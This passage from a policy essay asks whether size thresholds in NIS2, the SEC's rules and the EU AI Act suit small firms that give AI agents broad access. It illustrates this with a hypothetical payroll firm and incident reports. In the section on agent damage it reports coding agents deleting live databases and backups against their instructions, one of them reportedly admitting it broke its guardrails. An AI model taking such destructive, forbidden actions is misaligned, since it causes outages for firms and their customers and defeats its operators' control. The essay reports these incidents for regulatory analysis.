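These answers do not settle the matter, because the payroll firm in the example cut no jobs either, but took on 350 more clients with the same 12 people. Sales figures are a better test. In DSIT's survey, 77% of businesses using AI had seen no change in revenue since adopting it, while 12% had seen an increase. So few firms were growing quickly because of AI in early 2025, but a headcount threshold would exempt them along with the rest.

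### Tools that employees connect themselves

An owner may not know which AI tools have access to the firm's data. Verizon found that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of the people using AI on those devices, 67% used accounts that did not belong to their employer. An employer cannot see what an employee types into a private account, or close the account when the employee leaves.

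In Verizon's records from data loss prevention software, which warns a company when staff send out sensitive files, the use of unapproved AI services has become the third most common kind of non-malicious insider incident. Its share has quadrupled in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, though a payroll clerk would be more likely to paste in a spreadsheet of salaries. Verizon does not split these figures by firm size, and they may describe large firms better than small ones, since a 12-person firm rarely has such software.

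Most of this use involves chatbots, not agents. An attacker who takes over a chatbot account could get whatever the employee pasted into it, while an agent may also have permission to open the employee's mail and files.

### When an agent's access did damage

A breach at Vercel, an American company that hosts other firms' web applications, started with permissions of that kind. Vercel (2026) traced it to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) describes Context.ai as a platform that automates business tasks with AI.

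Context.ai said in its *Security Update* that an intruder had probably taken tokens belonging to some of its users in March 2026. The intruder then appears to have used one of them to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds its mail and documents. From there the intruder stole a limited amount of data belonging to Vercel's customers.

The AI was not at fault in this case, and any program with the same permissions would have been as useful to the thief. But tools that automate office work are of little use without access to mail and documents, so they tend to end up with such permissions.

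Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but a Vercel employee had signed up for its consumer product with a work account. Even a firm that NIS2 requires to check its suppliers can't send a questionnaire to a supplier it doesn't know about.

Agents have also done damage with no attacker involved. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small software company that mainly serves car rental firms. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted those customers. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, reported that the company's founder and its cloud provider both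 later said the data had been restored.

A similar accident had already happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club. During a server move, his coding agent deleted two and a half years of data and the backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). His cloud provider recovered the data within 24 hours, after he paid for faster support. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that he then made more backups in more places, tested every day that he could restore them and turned on deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

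Those precautions are cheap, and NIS2 already requires covered firms to keep backups. Human administrators have also deleted databases by mistake, but a firm with no database administrator can now give an AI agent the powers of one.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security firm Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, much less compare small firms with large ones, without knowing how many firms use agents and for how long.

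### Twelve staff, 400 clients and three sets of rules

Suppose the payroll firm now has 12 staff, 400 clients, 40,000 people to pay, and agents that can read clients' mail and send payments.

NIS2 still does not cover the firm, because payroll is not a listed activity, and none of the exceptions for small firms changes that. If the agents also managed clients' computer systems, the firm might count as a managed service provider, but its size would exempt it unless the government designated it individually. Clients that NIS2 covers would still have to check the firm's security.

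Rising sales probably would not change the firm's size class. If the original €3 million came from 50 clients, each paid €60,000 a year. At that rate, 400 clients would bring turnover to €24 million. But the firm's balance sheet would also have to exceed €10 million, and a firm of 12 people with laptops and rented software owns very little. The test works for a factory because it needs more machines to sell more goods, so its assets grow with its sales.

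The SEC's disclosure rules don't apply to the firm, because it is private. If ten of its clients were listed in the United States and an attacker stole all 40,000 sets of bank details, each listed client would judge only the loss of its own employees' details, perhaps 100 sets, and would probably find it immaterial, and nobody would have to consider the total. Regulation S-P protects the customers of brokers and advisers, so it would not cover those firms' own payroll data.

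Under the AI Act, the firm is a deployer because it uses the agents in its work. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. An agent that multiplies agreed pay by hours worked does not evaluate anyone, so it is probably not high-risk. In that case, these duties don't apply, and the firm only has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

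If a client asked the agent to recommend bonuses, the high-risk duties would apply from 2 December 2027. The Act would therefore regulate an agent that suggests a €200 bonus more strictly than one that could send 40,000 people's wages to the wrong accounts.

| Rule | Does it catch the firm? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, ordinary size rule | no | managing clients' computers, and growing out of the small class |
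| NIS2, exceptions for small firms | no | managing clients' computers, and designation by the government |
| SEC disclosure rules | no | listing its shares |
| AI Act, high-risk deployer duties | no | using an agent to evaluate workers |
| AI Act, AI literacy | yes | nothing |

EU data protection law applies to firms of any size that handle personal data for others. Such a firm must protect the data appropriately and tell its clients about a breach without undue delay. But nobody has to inspect the firm beforehand, and after a breach up to 400 clients might each have to notify an authority.

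On the earlier figures, a breach would cost outsiders €2.4 million, or €60 for each person paid, and the firm itself €60,000. With a 3% yearly chance of a breach, a rule that halved the harm would save €36,900 a year. That is less than the €63,600 the rule would cost, so exempting the firm would still be right. But if AI cut the cost of compliance to €32,600, as in the earlier example, the rule would be worth imposing. At the original 5,000 people, it would have saved only €5,400 a year.

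If the rule prevented only a tenth of the harm, it would save €7,380, less than it would cost either way. If the agents' extra access doubled the chance of a breach, a rule that halved the harm would be worth even the full €63,600 cost.

### What agents add to cloud software and outsourcing

Headcount was already a poor measure of risk before anyone used agents, as the eight-person DNS provider and the 30-person online payroll company show. Firms have also outsourced their security for years, so a small headcount did not always mean weak defences. On this view, agents continue an old trend that legislators knew about when they accepted size thresholds in 2022.

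Headcount was already generally a poor guide to how many clients a software company had, because its products cost almost nothing to copy. It was more reliable for bookkeepers, payroll bureaus and IT support companies, where each new client brought late timesheets, odd contracts and questions that somebody had to deal with. Cloud software made those workers faster, but firms still needed them, so their number remained a fair guide to how many clients the firm had. If AI agents can handle the odd cases too, headcount will become as misleading for these firms as it already was for software companies.

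Agents also have more power than most of the software they replace. With an ordinary online payroll program, a person at the client usually looks at the total and approves the payment. A firm that lets an agent approve payments removes that check, and firms will be tempted to do this because waiting for 400 approvals uses up much of the time the agent saved.

Outsourcing involved a decision by the owner and normally a contract, which could include security terms. But an employee can connect an AI tool to the firm's mail in a few minutes without asking anyone, as happened at Vercel.

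Firms can also use agents to write software they would otherwise buy. In the survey IDM reports, 32% of organisations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. When a 12-person firm writes a tool for its own use, the Cyber Resilience Act does not help, because there is no manufacturer to fix the tool's flaws.

Statistics offices could cheaply measure how far this has gone. The Census Bureau already asks a sample of about 1.2 million American businesses about AI. If it also asked how many clients each one serves and whether it uses agents, the answers would show whether firms with agents serve more clients per employee than similar firms without them.
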